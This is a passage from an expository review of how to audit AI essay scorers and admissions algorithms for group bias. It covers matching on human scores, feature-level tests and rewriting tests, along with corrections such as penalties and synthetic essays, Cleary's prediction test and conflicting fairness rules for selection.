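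Error in the human ratings would add to the pattern, as it does in any matching on human scores.

A rough calculation shows how much these two effects might explain. Suppose human scores follow a bell curve among both the European-language and the East Asian-language writers. The share of essays in each band then implies average scores of about 3.59 and 3.10, a difference of 0.49 points, and also implies how far apart the two groups are within each band. Suppose further that the human scores have a reliability of .8 within each group and that Gemma's scores rise one point for each point of true score. Without bias, the gap in a band would be

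expected AI gap = 0.8 × gap in human scores within the band + 0.2 × 0.49

| Band | Estimated gap in human scores | Expected AI gap without bias | Observed AI gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Medium | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

On these assumptions, about half of the observed gap in the low and medium bands, and nearly three quarters of it in the high band, could arise without bias, which would leave 0.08 to 0.17 points unexplained. If the reliability were .7, the unexplained gap would be 0.05 to 0.12 points. A different distribution of scores within the bands could increase the unexplained gap or eliminate it.

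Finer human scores would replace the most doubtful of these assumptions with data. If the raters' half-point scores for medium essays averaged 3.2 for one group and 2.9 for the other, the essays' position within the band would explain most of Gemma's 0.33-point gap, whereas it would explain none of the gap if both groups averaged 3.0. An auditor who also had the two raters' separate scores could estimate their error and apply the structural equation or errors-in-variables test. ETS has not released these scores with the public collection, but an auditor could have two new raters score a sample from each group. The comparison would still assume that the raters are fair.

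Gayed also cites a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu, which provides different evidence about German speakers. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and tested it on 880 essays from the same collection, 220 each by speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. The model scored all four groups higher than the raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, with an SMD of +0.29. The SMD does not involve matching within bands, so the position of essays within a band cannot explain this result. Compression would have lowered German speakers' SMD relative to the other groups', because German speakers had the highest human scores. The result therefore suggests that the model favored German speakers over the other groups. However, its training essays came from the same questions and the same four languages, so a GPT-3.5 scorer trained on different essays might behave differently.

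### Where the audits agree and conflict

Differences by gender are usually small. Burleigh and colleagues, Yang and colleagues and the French audit found little or no difference, though Litman and colleagues found larger ones. Yang and colleagues also cite an earlier test of GPT-4 that found no significant difference in bias by gender or first language. Gaps by language background appear more often, but the TOEFL and PERSUADE results show that differences in writing quality or topic can easily produce them.

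Audits have also repeatedly found that models compress scores toward the middle of the scale. GPT-4o almost never gave a 6, and Gemma put 60 percent of essays in the medium band, compared with 54 percent for human raters.

The audits conflict most clearly over Asian writers.

| Scorer | Writers and task | Asian writers' AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| E-rater | TOEFL essays from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Korea | Higher than human scores |
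| BERT-based scorer from a 2021 competition | Asian Americans' answers on a reading test | Higher than human scores |
| GPT-4o without sample essays | Asian Americans' PERSUADE essays | Lower than human scores, by more than for other groups |
| GPT-4o with sample essays | Asian and Pacific Islander students' ASAP 2.0 essays | No significant difference from human scores |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | TOEFL essays by Chinese, Japanese and Korean speakers | Lower than European-language writers' scores in the same human band |

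Some of this conflict arises only because the studies looked at different groups. An Asian American student may have grown up speaking English, while a TOEFL test taker in Seoul has learned it as a foreign language. But the scorers and their instructions differ too. An auditor who had read only the e-rater study would have looked for scores that were too high and might not have checked whether GPT-4o's scores were too low.

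Even overall severity differs unpredictably between models. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tested several LLMs on Estonian trial exam essays, 781 from grade 9 and 764 from grade 12. On a 27-point scale, Gemini 2.0 Flash was 1.1 points more severe than the human graders in grade 9 and 1.7 points more lenient in grade 12. GPT-4.1 was more lenient than the human graders in both grades, by 1.7 points in grade 9 and 4.7 in grade 12. Prompting it to be stricter reduced the grade 12 difference only to 4.3 points.

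Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study in which AI tools typically gave higher marks than human markers, unlike GPT-4o on the PERSUADE essays. *Differences between human and AI scoring*, a meta-analysis of English language assessments, found no significant average difference across all types of scorer, but results varied greatly. Purpose-built scorers differed little from human raters, while LLMs differed by an average of 1.14 standard deviations.

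In *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, Debelak and Ziegler (2026) tested a scorer built on DistilBERT, a small language model, and found signs of unfairness when they compared human and AI scores across essay topics. If one group writes about a topic more often than another group does, as the non-native writers in PERSUADE did, a scorer that is too severe on that topic will lower the first group's average.

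An audit's result therefore depends on its questions and raters as well as on the model, prompt and rubric. The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests, because several reuse PERSUADE or the same TOEFL collection. Any peculiarity in a collection's raters or questions can affect every study that uses it.

The evidence is also out of date. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma 3 came out in 2024 or 2025, and no published audit appears to compare how a model released in 2026 scores different groups of students. Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian exam essays included newer models but had no information about the students.

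## Tracing the cause of a group difference and correcting it

When a scorer gives two groups different scores for equally good work, the auditor still has to find the cause. A scorer that rewards words copied from the question needs a different correction from one that penalizes a dialect. Ramineni and Williamson combined statistical analysis with human review to investigate the gaps between e-rater and human scores on the GRE.

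### Differential feature functioning

If the scorer has named features, the auditor can test them one at a time. In *Differential Feature Functioning in Automated Essay Scoring*, Zhang, Dorans and colleagues (2017) extended differential item functioning (DIF) from test questions to text features. A feature has differential feature functioning (DFF) if, among writers with the same overall score, its average value differs between groups. The overall score can come from the AI scorer or a human rater.

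Like DIF, DFF does not prove bias, because two groups with the same overall scores may have different strengths.

Johnson and McCaffrey show algebraically that DFF can also point to the wrong feature. Suppose that a scorer averages two equally precise features, punctuation and vocabulary, and that each equals the essay's true score plus random error. The focal group is students who dictate their essays to software that omits commas, which makes their punctuation feature 0.4 points too low. If the auditor matches essays on the AI score, then

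apparent DFF in vocabulary = (bias in vocabulary − bias in punctuation) / 2

| Real bias in punctuation | Real bias in vocabulary | Apparent DFF in punctuation | Apparent DFF in vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the unbiased vocabulary feature seems to favor the focal group. Focal-group students lose points on punctuation, so those who reach a given AI score have better vocabulary than other students with that score. In the second row, both features are biased but neither shows DFF, just as DIF analysis misses a bias that affects every item.

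Matching on a human score would expose the shared bias in this example, because the raters do not use the features. But when groups differ in ability, error in the human scores creates false group differences, which are largest for the features most closely related to true scores. The auditor might then discard the scorer's best features.

### Features in the third reading question

Errors-in-variables regression avoids this problem by correcting for rater error. Johnson and McCaffrey used it to investigate the 0.22-point gap in favor of Asian students over American Indian and Alaska Native students on the third reading question. For each character pair that the scorer uses as a feature, they estimated how much more often one group used the pair than the other at the same true score, then multiplied that difference by the pair's weight in the scoring formula. The result is the pair's contribution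 to the gap, so a pair with almost no weight contributes little even if the groups use it at very different rates.

The five pairs that most favored Asian students were "pr," "ua," "id," "tw" and "mo." All but "pr" appear in words from the question, which asked students to identify "two distinct sides" and say which was "more persuasive." Asian students repeated those words more often. They also used more distinct pairs, an average of 127 compared with 82, and the weights were somewhat more often positive than negative. This accounted for about 0.07 points of the gap.

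Subject experts have to decide whether the advantage is unfair, using the definition of the construct, because the analysis doesn't settle this. Repeating words from the question may show that a student is answering it, or it may only pad the response.

Large language models have no list of features to test. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, a 2024 review, suggests saliency methods, which estimate how much each part of a response contributed to its score. It says these methods may be crucial when a generative AI system scores responses and there are no human ratings for comparison. Many of them require access to the model's internal calculations, which vendors seldom provide.

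### Rewriting tests

A rewriting test requires only the scores. The auditor changes the style or dialect of a response, keeps its content, and has the AI score both versions. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) defines an unbiased LLM judge as one for which

average score of rewritten responses = average score of originals

whenever the rewriting preserves the facts and the logic.

It is hard to change an essay's style without changing anything else. An LLM asked to make an essay sound less fluent may also drop a qualification or weaken an example. *Style over Substance?* (2026), which tests LLMs as reviewers of scientific papers, therefore bases its rewriting instructions on specific features that linguists have described. It then checks that each rewrite has the same content and the intended style before any model reviews it. Auditors of essay scorers should do the same, preferably having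 human readers who do not know the test's purpose check the rewrites.

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three versions of every answer, one with grammar errors, one in informal language and one with non-native phrasing. For example, the informal version of one algebra solution included "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides." Two open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored all the answers from 1 to 10, under instructions not to take off points for grammar, style, informal language or nonstandard English.

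Both models took points off the essays anyway. The table shows the average loss compared with the original essay.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six losses were statistically significant. In mathematics and programming, only one of the 12 comparisons was significant. Qwen took 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing (p = .017), but one such result in 12 could easily be due to chance.

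Jadhav and colleagues have limited evidence for their conclusion that the models graded mathematics and programming fairly. The original answers were all correct, and the models gave most of the mathematics answers nearly perfect scores. The test therefore provides little information about how fairly the models grade partly correct answers, where a grader has to decide whether an odd sentence shows a misunderstanding or only unusual English.

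The essay results are stronger but also have gaps. The paper reports no independent check that the rewritten essays made their arguments as clearly as the originals. Every model received the instructions to ignore style, so the experiment shows that the instructions did not eliminate the penalty but cannot show whether they reduced it.

The gap a style penalty produces between groups depends on the size of the penalty and how often each group writes in that style. If 40 percent of focal-group essays and 5 percent of reference-group essays resembled the non-native versions, Llama's 1.35-point penalty would produce a gap of 1.35 × (0.40 − 0.05), or about 0.47 points. The auditor can estimate those percentages from real essays.

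### When style belongs to the construct

The experiment's instructions limited the construct to content, so any penalty for style was an error. Taking points off for "u gotta" would be correct on a test of formal writing but usually wrong on a history test, unless the phrasing made the answer unclear.

Style can account for a substantial part of a group difference. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) studied PERSUADE essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Students from richer families scored 0.67 points higher on the six-point scale than students from poorer families. The researchers had an LLM rewrite each essay several times, changing the wording but keeping the argument, and then scored every version with a statistical model trained on the human scores. If the rewrites put all students' arguments into comparable styles, the gap that remains after rewriting reflects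 content, and the part that disappears reflects style or differences in how raters scored the two groups.

By this method, content accounted for 69 percent of the gap (0.46 points), style for 26 percent (0.17 points) and scoring for 5 percent (0.03 points). Style's share rose from around 25 percent in grade 6 to over 40 percent in grade 11.

Dividing the score gap into content and style depends on three assumptions. Content and style must contribute separately to the score, the rewrites must preserve content, and rewriting must change scores by the same average amount in both groups when content is equal. If the LLM also repaired muddled arguments, and poorer students' essays contained more of them, the method would count some of the content gap as style.

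Whether the 0.17-point gap is bias depends on the purpose of the test. Style is part of persuasive writing, so the gap may reflect a real difference in skill, perhaps due to unequal schooling. If the same scorer graded science explanations, a similar gap would be a reason to change the scorer. When a rubric gives style some weight, the auditor can have trained raters score the same pairs of essays. If the raters take off 0.5 points for informal language and the AI takes off 1.9, the raters' scores don't support most of the AI's penalty.

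### Inferring the writer's group

An LLM might also infer who wrote an essay and score it differently for that reason. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors were larger for non-native writers whose language background it had guessed correctly. When they controlled for the human score, language background explained 9.3 percent of the variation in signed scoring errors among the writers GPT-4o had classified correctly, but no significant share among the others.

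Even this does not show that GPT-4o used its inference, because the non-native writers it recognized probably had the most unusual phrasing. The relationship also varied by topic. For non-native writers, correct guesses were associated with a significantly more positive error on three topics but a significantly more negative one on another.

Researchers can also look for group information inside a model. Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, fine-tuned the language model XLNet to score PERSUADE essays. They then tried to predict the students' demographics from the internal values the model used to calculate its scores. The predictions were poor on nearly every topic, with a kappa of .4 or less. The exception was English-learner status on the distance-learning topic, where kappa was .75.

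As Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge, this does not show that the model uses the information. A value that represents grammar errors will help predict who is learning English, but it may affect scores only because grammar is part of the rubric. A more direct test is to give an LLM the same essay with different statements about the writer's first language. If the scores differ, the model is responding to the writer's apparent background.

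### Dropping the task or using human raters

The simplest remedy is to remove the task, as test developers often do when experts confirm that an item with DIF is unfair. This works if the test has many similar tasks. A test with two essays would lose half its evidence about writing, and a test with one would lose all of it.

Human scoring keeps the task but costs more, and it helps only if the raters are fairer than the AI. A compromise is to use the AI to check the human score. ETS used e-rater this way on the GRE in the period Ramineni and Williamson studied, with limits on how far the two scores could differ. They report that this prevented e-rater's group differences from harming test takers' scores.

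### Removing features

Developers can instead remove the features that differ most between groups. Loukina and colleagues tried this with their speech scorer. They removed the 43 of its 77 features for which native language explained more than 3 percent of the variation among answers with the same human score. They also tried training a separate scorer for each native language. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in signed errors native language explained.

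| Scorer | Correlation with human scores | Native language alone | After controlling for human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 features | .71 | 1.7% | 6.2% |
| 34 features | .67 | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| Separate scorers by language | .72 | Not significant | 13.5% |

Removing features halved the difference between native-language groups among answers with the same human score, and modestly reduced accuracy. But the overall difference between AI and human scores became more closely related to native language, probably because a less accurate scorer compresses scores into a narrower range.

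Removing features can also narrow what the test measures. If second-language writers make more grammar errors, a developer could reduce the group difference by removing grammar features, but the score would then leave out a skill in the rubric.

### Constraints and penalties

A developer can keep all the features and change their weights. Johnson and McCaffrey describe two ways to do this for a scorer that adds up weighted features. Both rely on the fact that the scorer's group effect, meaning how much higher or lower it scores a group at the same true score, is a sum over features:

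group effect = sum of (feature's weight × group difference in that feature at equal true score)

Constrained optimization finds the weights that best predict human scores while making every group effect exactly zero. Seven groups require six constraints. Each constraint can reduce accuracy, and adding more may make the result depend more on the particular essays in the training sample.

A penalty allows some group difference but makes it costly. The developer chooses the weights that minimize

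sum over responses of (H − M)² + λ × sum over groups of (group effect − average group effect)²

H is the human score, M is the AI score, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty for a group difference. When λ is zero, only accuracy counts. As λ grows, the solution approaches the constrained one.

Johnson and McCaffrey tried nine values of λ, from 1 to 100 million, on the third reading question. The values had to be large because the first sum covers about 16,200 responses and the second covers only seven groups. The penalty had little effect at values up to 10,000. At 1 million, it removed much of the group difference, while the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) fell from .62 to .60. Higher values removed most of the remaining difference but reduced accuracy further. Johnson and McCaffrey consider even .60 quite low and suggest that the best decision might be either not to use automated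 scoring for this question or to build a scorer with different features.

In *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays*, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019) applied a similar penalty to the TOEFL, the GRE and Praxis Core, a test for future teachers. Their formula combined human scores with computer-generated features, and they report that the penalty reduced differences between groups.

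A penalty does not distinguish between features that belong to the construct and features that don't, so it may lower the weight of sound evidence because that evidence differs between groups. Reducing differences by language can also increase differences by gender, and bringing one group's AI scores closer to its human scores can move another group's further away. Like the tests used to flag group differences, Johnson and McCaffrey's constraints and penalties depend on the human scores being fair.

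### Changing what an LLM reads

Users of a prompted LLM usually cannot change its weights, but they can change its instructions, the sample essays in the prompt or the text it scores. Jadhav and colleagues' results show that telling the model to ignore style is not enough by itself. If the assessment is not meant to measure style, the school could have another model rewrite every response in plain standard English before scoring. This treats all students alike, but the rewriting may add or remove content, so the school would have to check for such changes in every group. Rewriting would also leave most of the socioeconomic gap in PERSUADE, since Kunievsky and Pertusi attribute over two thirds of that gap to content.

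### Adding training essays

If the scorer learned from too few essays by a group, more essays from that group may help. Real essays are expensive to collect and score, so researchers have tried using LLMs to generate new ones. Badola, Zhang and Li (2026), in *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, trained a small language model on 10,875 PERSUADE essays and tested it on 2,000 others. They then gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o sets of five essays with the same score, written by students of one racial or ethnic group. The LLMs had to guess the group and write new essays that matched the set's style and would earn the same score.

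The models were poor at guessing which group had written the samples. GPT-4 tended to guess "Asian" and GPT-4o tended to guess "white," regardless of the actual group. The researchers added the generated essays for every group except white students to the training data, keeping essays with correct guesses separate from those with incorrect guesses. The table shows the standardized mean difference (SMD) between AI and human scores for each version of the scorer.

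| Training essays | Asian | Black | Hispanic | Other | White | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real essays only | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, correct guesses | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plus GPT-4, incorrect guesses | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Plus GPT-4o, correct guesses | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
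| Plus GPT-4o, incorrect guesses | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The original scorer scored all five groups too high by nearly the same amount. Adding the generated essays mostly removed this shared error, which subtracting about 0.15 standard deviations from every score would also have done. Every SMD moved closer to zero as a result, and Badola and colleagues conclude from this that the added essays can reduce bias. But the differences between groups did not shrink, and they were larger with GPT-4o's essays. The test sample included only 98 essays by Asian students, so small changes in that group's SMD may be due to chance.

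Overall agreement with human scores hardly changed. Quadratic weighted kappa was .826 before and between .825 and .833 after. Essays with incorrect guesses worked about as well as those with correct ones, so there is little evidence that the improvement came from imitating a group's style. A fairer comparison would add the same number of generated essays without reference to race.

### Separate adjustments by group

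If a scorer takes 0.2 points off a group's essays on average, adding 0.2 points to each of that group's scores corrects the average, but students from different groups who hand in identical essays would then get different scores. If the scorer penalizes a dialect that only some members of the group use, the adjustment would give too little to those who use it and an undeserved bonus to those who don't. It also requires knowing every student's group, including that of students who prefer not to say.

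Training separate scorers has similar effects. In the speech study, it removed the overall differences between AI and human scores but more than doubled the differences among speakers with the same human score. Adjusting scores by race in American admissions would also conflict with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions.

Yao and colleagues used a penalty partly because the same scoring rules must normally apply to all test takers. The developer uses group labels to choose the formula but not to score essays, so identical essays get the same score. A school should still get legal advice before using race to choose the formula.

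### Testing the corrected scorer

A corrected scorer needs to be tested on a fresh sample of responses, because the correction fits chance differences in the old sample along with real ones. Suppose the scorer's true penalty for a group is 0.10 points but the audit sample happens to show 0.16. A correction that brings the gap in that sample to zero will give future test takers in the group an average of 0.06 points too many, yet rescoring the same essays would show no gap.

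Trying several corrections and keeping the best one makes this worse. Badola and colleagues, for example, selected each version of their scorer by its performance on the same 2,000 essays they used to report the results. The developer should choose the correction using one set of essays and test it on a separate set. The second test should cover accuracy and all the groups in the original audit, since the correction may have moved the problem to a group that had none before.

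## Testing prediction and selection in admissions

A scorer that passes every test described so far gives equally able applicants the same scores on average. An admissions office needs more than that, because it uses the scores to predict how applicants will do at university and to choose among them. Even if the scores measure everyone equally well, the office's predictions can be too high for one group, and its mistakes can affect another group more.

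### Cleary's test

The classic check on predictions comes from Cleary's *Test Bias* (1966), an ETS report, and a 1968 journal article with the same main title. As mentioned earlier, Cleary called a test biased for a group if its predictions for the group's members are consistently too high or too low. To apply this definition, the auditor takes the students a university admitted and fits a regression to their later grades, Y:

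Y = b0 + b1 × M + b2 × G + b3 × M × G + error

M is the AI score, and G is 0 for the reference group and 1 for the focal group. The coefficient b2 is the difference between the groups' intercepts, and b3 is the difference between their slopes. If both are zero, the same score predicts the same grades in both groups, which psychometricians call prediction invariance.

Suppose an AI scorer grades application essays from 1 to 6, and the regression gives these lines for first-year grades on a four-point scale:

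reference group: grade = 1.4 + 0.4 × M

focal group: grade = 1.2 + 0.4 × M

Students who scored 4 on the test have an average grade of 3.0 in the reference group and 2.8 in the focal group. A university that uses the reference group's regression line for everyone will overpredict focal-group grades by 0.2 at every score. By Cleary's definition, the test is biased in the focal group's favor.

Slopes can differ too. If the focal group's line were 2.2 + 0.2 × M, the two lines would cross at a score of 4. The reference group's line would then underpredict the grades of focal-group students who scored 2 by 0.4, and overpredict the grades of those who scored 6 by the same amount. The coefficient b2 would be 0.8, the gap at a score of zero, which nobody can get. The auditor should therefore report the gap at real scores, especially those near the cutoff.

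### How fair measurement causes overprediction

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, summarize the main findings of research on differential prediction. Standardized tests tend to overpredict the college grades of ethnic minorities and underpredict those of women. The overprediction can arise even when a test measures everyone in the same way, though some researchers have taken it as proof that the tests favor minorities.

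Suppose that in both groups the AI score equals the applicant's ability plus random error, with a reliability of 0.8 within each group. The reference group's average ability is 0 and the focal group's is −1. The best estimate of an applicant's ability is

expected ability = 0.8 × M + 0.2 × group average

This is Kelley's formula, which dates from 1927 and also explains why matching on a human score can mislead. For applicants with the same score, expected ability is 0.2 lower in the focal group. If later performance rises by one unit for each unit of ability in both groups, the regression lines will be parallel and their intercepts will differ by 0.2. In general,

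expected intercept gap = effect of ability on performance × (1 − reliability) × difference in average ability

Reliability here is the reliability of the score as a measure of the applicant, not of one essay. It will often be below 0.8 when the score comes from a single essay. At a reliability of 0.5, the gap would be 0.5.

Removing the gap would require biased measurement. If the scorer took 0.25 points off every focal-group essay, the average ability of focal-group applicants with a given score would rise by 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.2. The two lines would then coincide, and the scorer would pass Cleary's test because it penalized the focal group. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) cites proofs by Roger Millsap that when groups differ in ability, measurement invariance and prediction invariance cannot both hold except in unusual cases. Millsap's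 *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) gives conditions under which intercepts differ even though measurement is equivalent.

An auditor should therefore compare the observed intercept gap with the expected one, not with zero. In the example, an overprediction of only 0.1 would suggest that the scorer is taking about 0.125 points off the focal group's essays. This comparison requires an estimate of the real difference in ability, which has to come from the measurement tests in earlier sections.

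Reversing the regression can reverse the apparent direction of bias, so either regression alone can mislead. Suppose grades also have a reliability of 0.8 as a measure of ability. The test seems to favor the focal group when students with the same scores are compared, because the group's grades are 0.2 lower, but it seems to penalize the group when students are matched on grades, because the group's scores are then 0.2 lower.

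Borsboom and colleagues argue that bias should mean a failure of measurement invariance, partly because prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of later outcome and when to measure it. That is a good reason not to call every intercept gap bias. The auditor should report the gap whether or not it counts as bias, because admitting students on inflated predictions creates a practical problem for the university and for the students who struggle there.

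### Other explanations for overprediction

Culpepper and colleagues examined how much of the gap measurement error explains. They used SAT scores and high school grades to predict the first-year grades of Black, Hispanic and white students who entered 176 colleges between 2006 and 2008. When they corrected for error in the predictors, nearly a quarter of the statistically significant intercept differences stopped being significant, but most remained so. Measurement error is probably part of the explanation, though such corrections also make estimates less precise, which alone can make a result lose significance.

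The researchers also found signs of measurement bias in the SAT's math section. Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students with the same level of the ability that the predictors all measure. Measurement invariance failed in 74.5 percent of the comparisons of Black and white students and 29.9 percent of those of Hispanic and white students. The researchers found no such difference on the writing section. For these results, they assumed that at least one of the predictors is unbiased.

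The researchers found intercept gaps in grades more often where they had also found a math penalty, even though the arithmetic above implies that a penalty on math scores should reduce overprediction. One possible reason is that both differences are easier to detect in larger groups of students.

Other proposed causes are that professors grade a group too harshly, or that its members perform worse in college because they fear confirming a stereotype. Measurement error is a poor explanation for the underprediction of women's grades. Women have averaged lower than men on the SAT's math section, so error in those scores should cause overprediction.

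### Unequal mistakes at the cutoff

Even when a test measures ability the same way in every group, decisions based on a cutoff score can still be more accurate for some groups than for others. Borsboom and colleagues give an example in which every applicant is suitable and a test rejects anyone who scores below 0. Each score equals the applicant's ability plus an error with a standard deviation of 1.

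| | Lower-scoring group | Higher-scoring group |
|---|---|---|
| Share with an ability of 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Share with an ability of 2 | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of rejection at an ability of 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Chance of rejection at an ability of 2 | 2% | 2% |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 13% | 5% |

Two people of equal ability have the same chance of rejection, whatever their group. But suitable applicants from the lower-scoring group are more likely to have ability just above the cutoff, so the test rejects them at more than twice the rate of suitable applicants from the other group.

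The researchers also simulated two groups of equal size whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart. They accepted either the top 5 percent or the top 25 percent of all applicants. The share of suitable applicants accepted was consistently 5 to 10 percentage points higher in the higher-scoring group. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted applicants who were suitable differed between the groups by as much as 20 points. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrected some errors in the original proofs and showed that the conflict does not depend on normally distributed abilities or a particular kind of test.

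Better measurement near the cutoff reduces the problem. A university could ask every applicant with a borderline score for a second essay. It should not rely on a vendor's reliability figure, because applicants to the same university tend to resemble one another, and reliability is lower when true scores vary less. Suppose a score has a true variance of 0.9 and an error variance of 0.1 in the general population, for a reliability of .90. If the true variance among one university's applicants is only 0.3, with the same error variance, the reliability there is 0.3 / 0.4, or .75.

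Another remedy, based on Kelley's formula, is to adjust each applicant's score toward their group's average. This makes predictions more accurate, but applicants with identical scores could then get different decisions because of their group. The statistician Howard Wainer, whom Borsboom and colleagues quote, accepts such adjustments for diagnosis but not for a contest. His objection applies to admissions because applicants compete for places.

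### Rival rules for selection

In the early 1970s, psychometricians proposed several rules for the decisions themselves, which Hutchinson and Mitchell restate in modern terms. In the table, a successful applicant is one who would do well enough if admitted.

| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Thorndike (1971) | The same ratio of admitted applicants to successful applicants in each group |
| Cole (1973) | The same true positive rate: the share of successful applicants who are admitted |
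| Linn (1973) | The same precision: the share of admitted applicants who succeed |
| Four-fifths rule | An admission rate at least 80 percent of the highest group's |

Machine-learning researchers now call Cole's rule equal opportunity. Some accounts wrongly define it as equal false positive rates, which concern applicants who would not succeed if admitted. Linn described equal precision without recommending it. The four-fifths rule is a rough form of independence.

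A university could satisfy every rule here except Linn's without being able to tell which applicants would succeed. If 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another would succeed, admitting those percentages at random would satisfy Thorndike's rule. Admitting half of each group at random would satisfy both Cole's rule and the four-fifths rule.

Richard Darlington compared several definitions of test fairness by asking how strongly group membership may correlate with test scores before a test counts as unfair under each one. The answers below follow from his formulas, assuming group membership correlates .20 with later grades.

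| Definition | Scores correlate .50 with grades | Scores correlate .80 with grades |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: equal prediction | .40 | .25 |
| Thorndike: equal ratio | .20 | .20 |
| Scores unrelated to group at equal grades | .10 | .16 |
| Scores unrelated to group | 0 | 0 |

A less accurate test can have larger score differences between groups and still be fair by Cleary's definition, but it must have smaller ones to be fair by the third definition, which is separation with grades as the true standing. The first three definitions agree only when the test predicts grades perfectly or the groups earn the same grades.

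### Why the rules conflict

The conflict also appears in simple counts. In this example, 60 percent of the reference group and 40 percent of the focal group would succeed. The university is choosing between two AI systems that treat the reference group identically.

| | Reference group, either system | Focal group, system A | Focal group, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
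| Would succeed | 1,200 | 800 | 800 |
| Admitted | 1,050 | 700 | 875 |
| Admitted and would succeed | 840 | 560 | 560 |
| True positive rate | .70 | .70 | .70 |
| Precision | .80 | .80 | .64 |
| False positive rate | .26 | .12 | .26 |
| Admission rate | 52.5% | 35% | 44% |

System A satisfies Cole and Linn, and also Thorndike, since the ratio of admitted to successful applicants is .875 in both groups. But an applicant who would fail is more than twice as likely to get in from the reference group. System B equalizes that risk and loses equal precision. The reason is that

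false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) / precision × success rate / (1 − success rate)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and precision but different success rates, their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are systems that admit nobody who would fail or nobody who would succeed. Heesen and Romeijn trace two well-known 2017 results on algorithmic fairness, by Kleinberg and colleagues and by Chouldechova, to the same arithmetic.

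The four-fifths rule favors the worse system here. System B passes because its admission rate for the focal group is 83 percent of the reference group's, while system A fails at 67 percent. System B admits 175 more focal-group applicants than system A, but none of those additional applicants would succeed, which an auditor could not know from the admission rates alone.

One selection rule is seldom clearly better than another, so the university has to decide which mistake is worse. Rejecting someone who would have succeeded denies that person an opportunity, while admitting someone who fails may leave them with debt and no degree. Researchers in the 1970s, including Thorndike and Linn, concluded that the choice of a rule depends on values. An audit plan should state, before anyone sees the results, which mistakes the university most wants to avoid and why.

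### Differential algorithmic functioning

The rules of Thorndike, Cole and Linn all depend on who would succeed, which a university cannot know when it decides. Suk and Han (2023), in *A Psychometric Framework for Evaluating Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, propose a test that needs only the decisions, the applicants' groups and a justified attribute W, meaning a legitimate basis for the decision. It adapts differential item functioning (DIF) by treating an algorithm's decision like the answer to a test question. An algorithm has no differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) if, at every level of W,

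P(admit | W, reference group) = P(admit | W, focal group)

DAF is uniform if the odds ratio between the groups is the same at every level of W, and nonuniform otherwise. An algorithm with nonuniform DAF might treat top applicants from both groups alike but reject average applicants from the focal group more often than those from the reference group.

Suk and Han adapt three DIF methods. The Mantel-Haenszel test may miss nonuniform differences, as it may in DIF analysis. Logistic regression detects both uniform and nonuniform differences, but it can flag differences that don't exist if the real relationship between W and the decisions has a different shape from the one the model assumes.

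The third method uses machine learning to predict each decision from W alone, without assuming the shape of the relationship between them. It then calculates each applicant's residual, which is the decision (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability of admission. An applicant with a 40 percent predicted chance has a residual of +0.6 if admitted and −0.4 if rejected. A difference between the groups' average residuals indicates uniform DAF, and a difference between their average squared residuals indicates nonuniform DAF. A combined statistic tests for both.

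To demonstrate the methods, Suk and Han built an algorithm that recommends which children should repeat kindergarten. Their data covered 11,532 American pupils who attended kindergarten in 1998–99. The algorithm used 60 variables, including gender, race, ethnicity and poverty, to estimate each child's probability of repeating the year. It recommended repeating if the probability reached a threshold, and the researchers tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.50. The justified attribute was a combination of six test scores in reading, math and general knowledge.

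All three methods found DAF by gender, race and ethnicity at thresholds up to 0.40. For poverty, the residual method found nonuniform DAF below 0.40, while logistic regression found none at any threshold. Overall recommendation rates differed between groups at every threshold.

Suk and Han conclude that a threshold above 0.40 can eliminate differential algorithmic functioning (DAF) in the algorithm. The evidence for this is weak, because few children repeat kindergarten and raising the threshold means even fewer are recommended for it. The tests may have stopped detecting differences because there were too few recommendations to compare. An auditor should report the size of the remaining gap and its margin of error before calling such an algorithm fair.

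### Choosing the justified attribute

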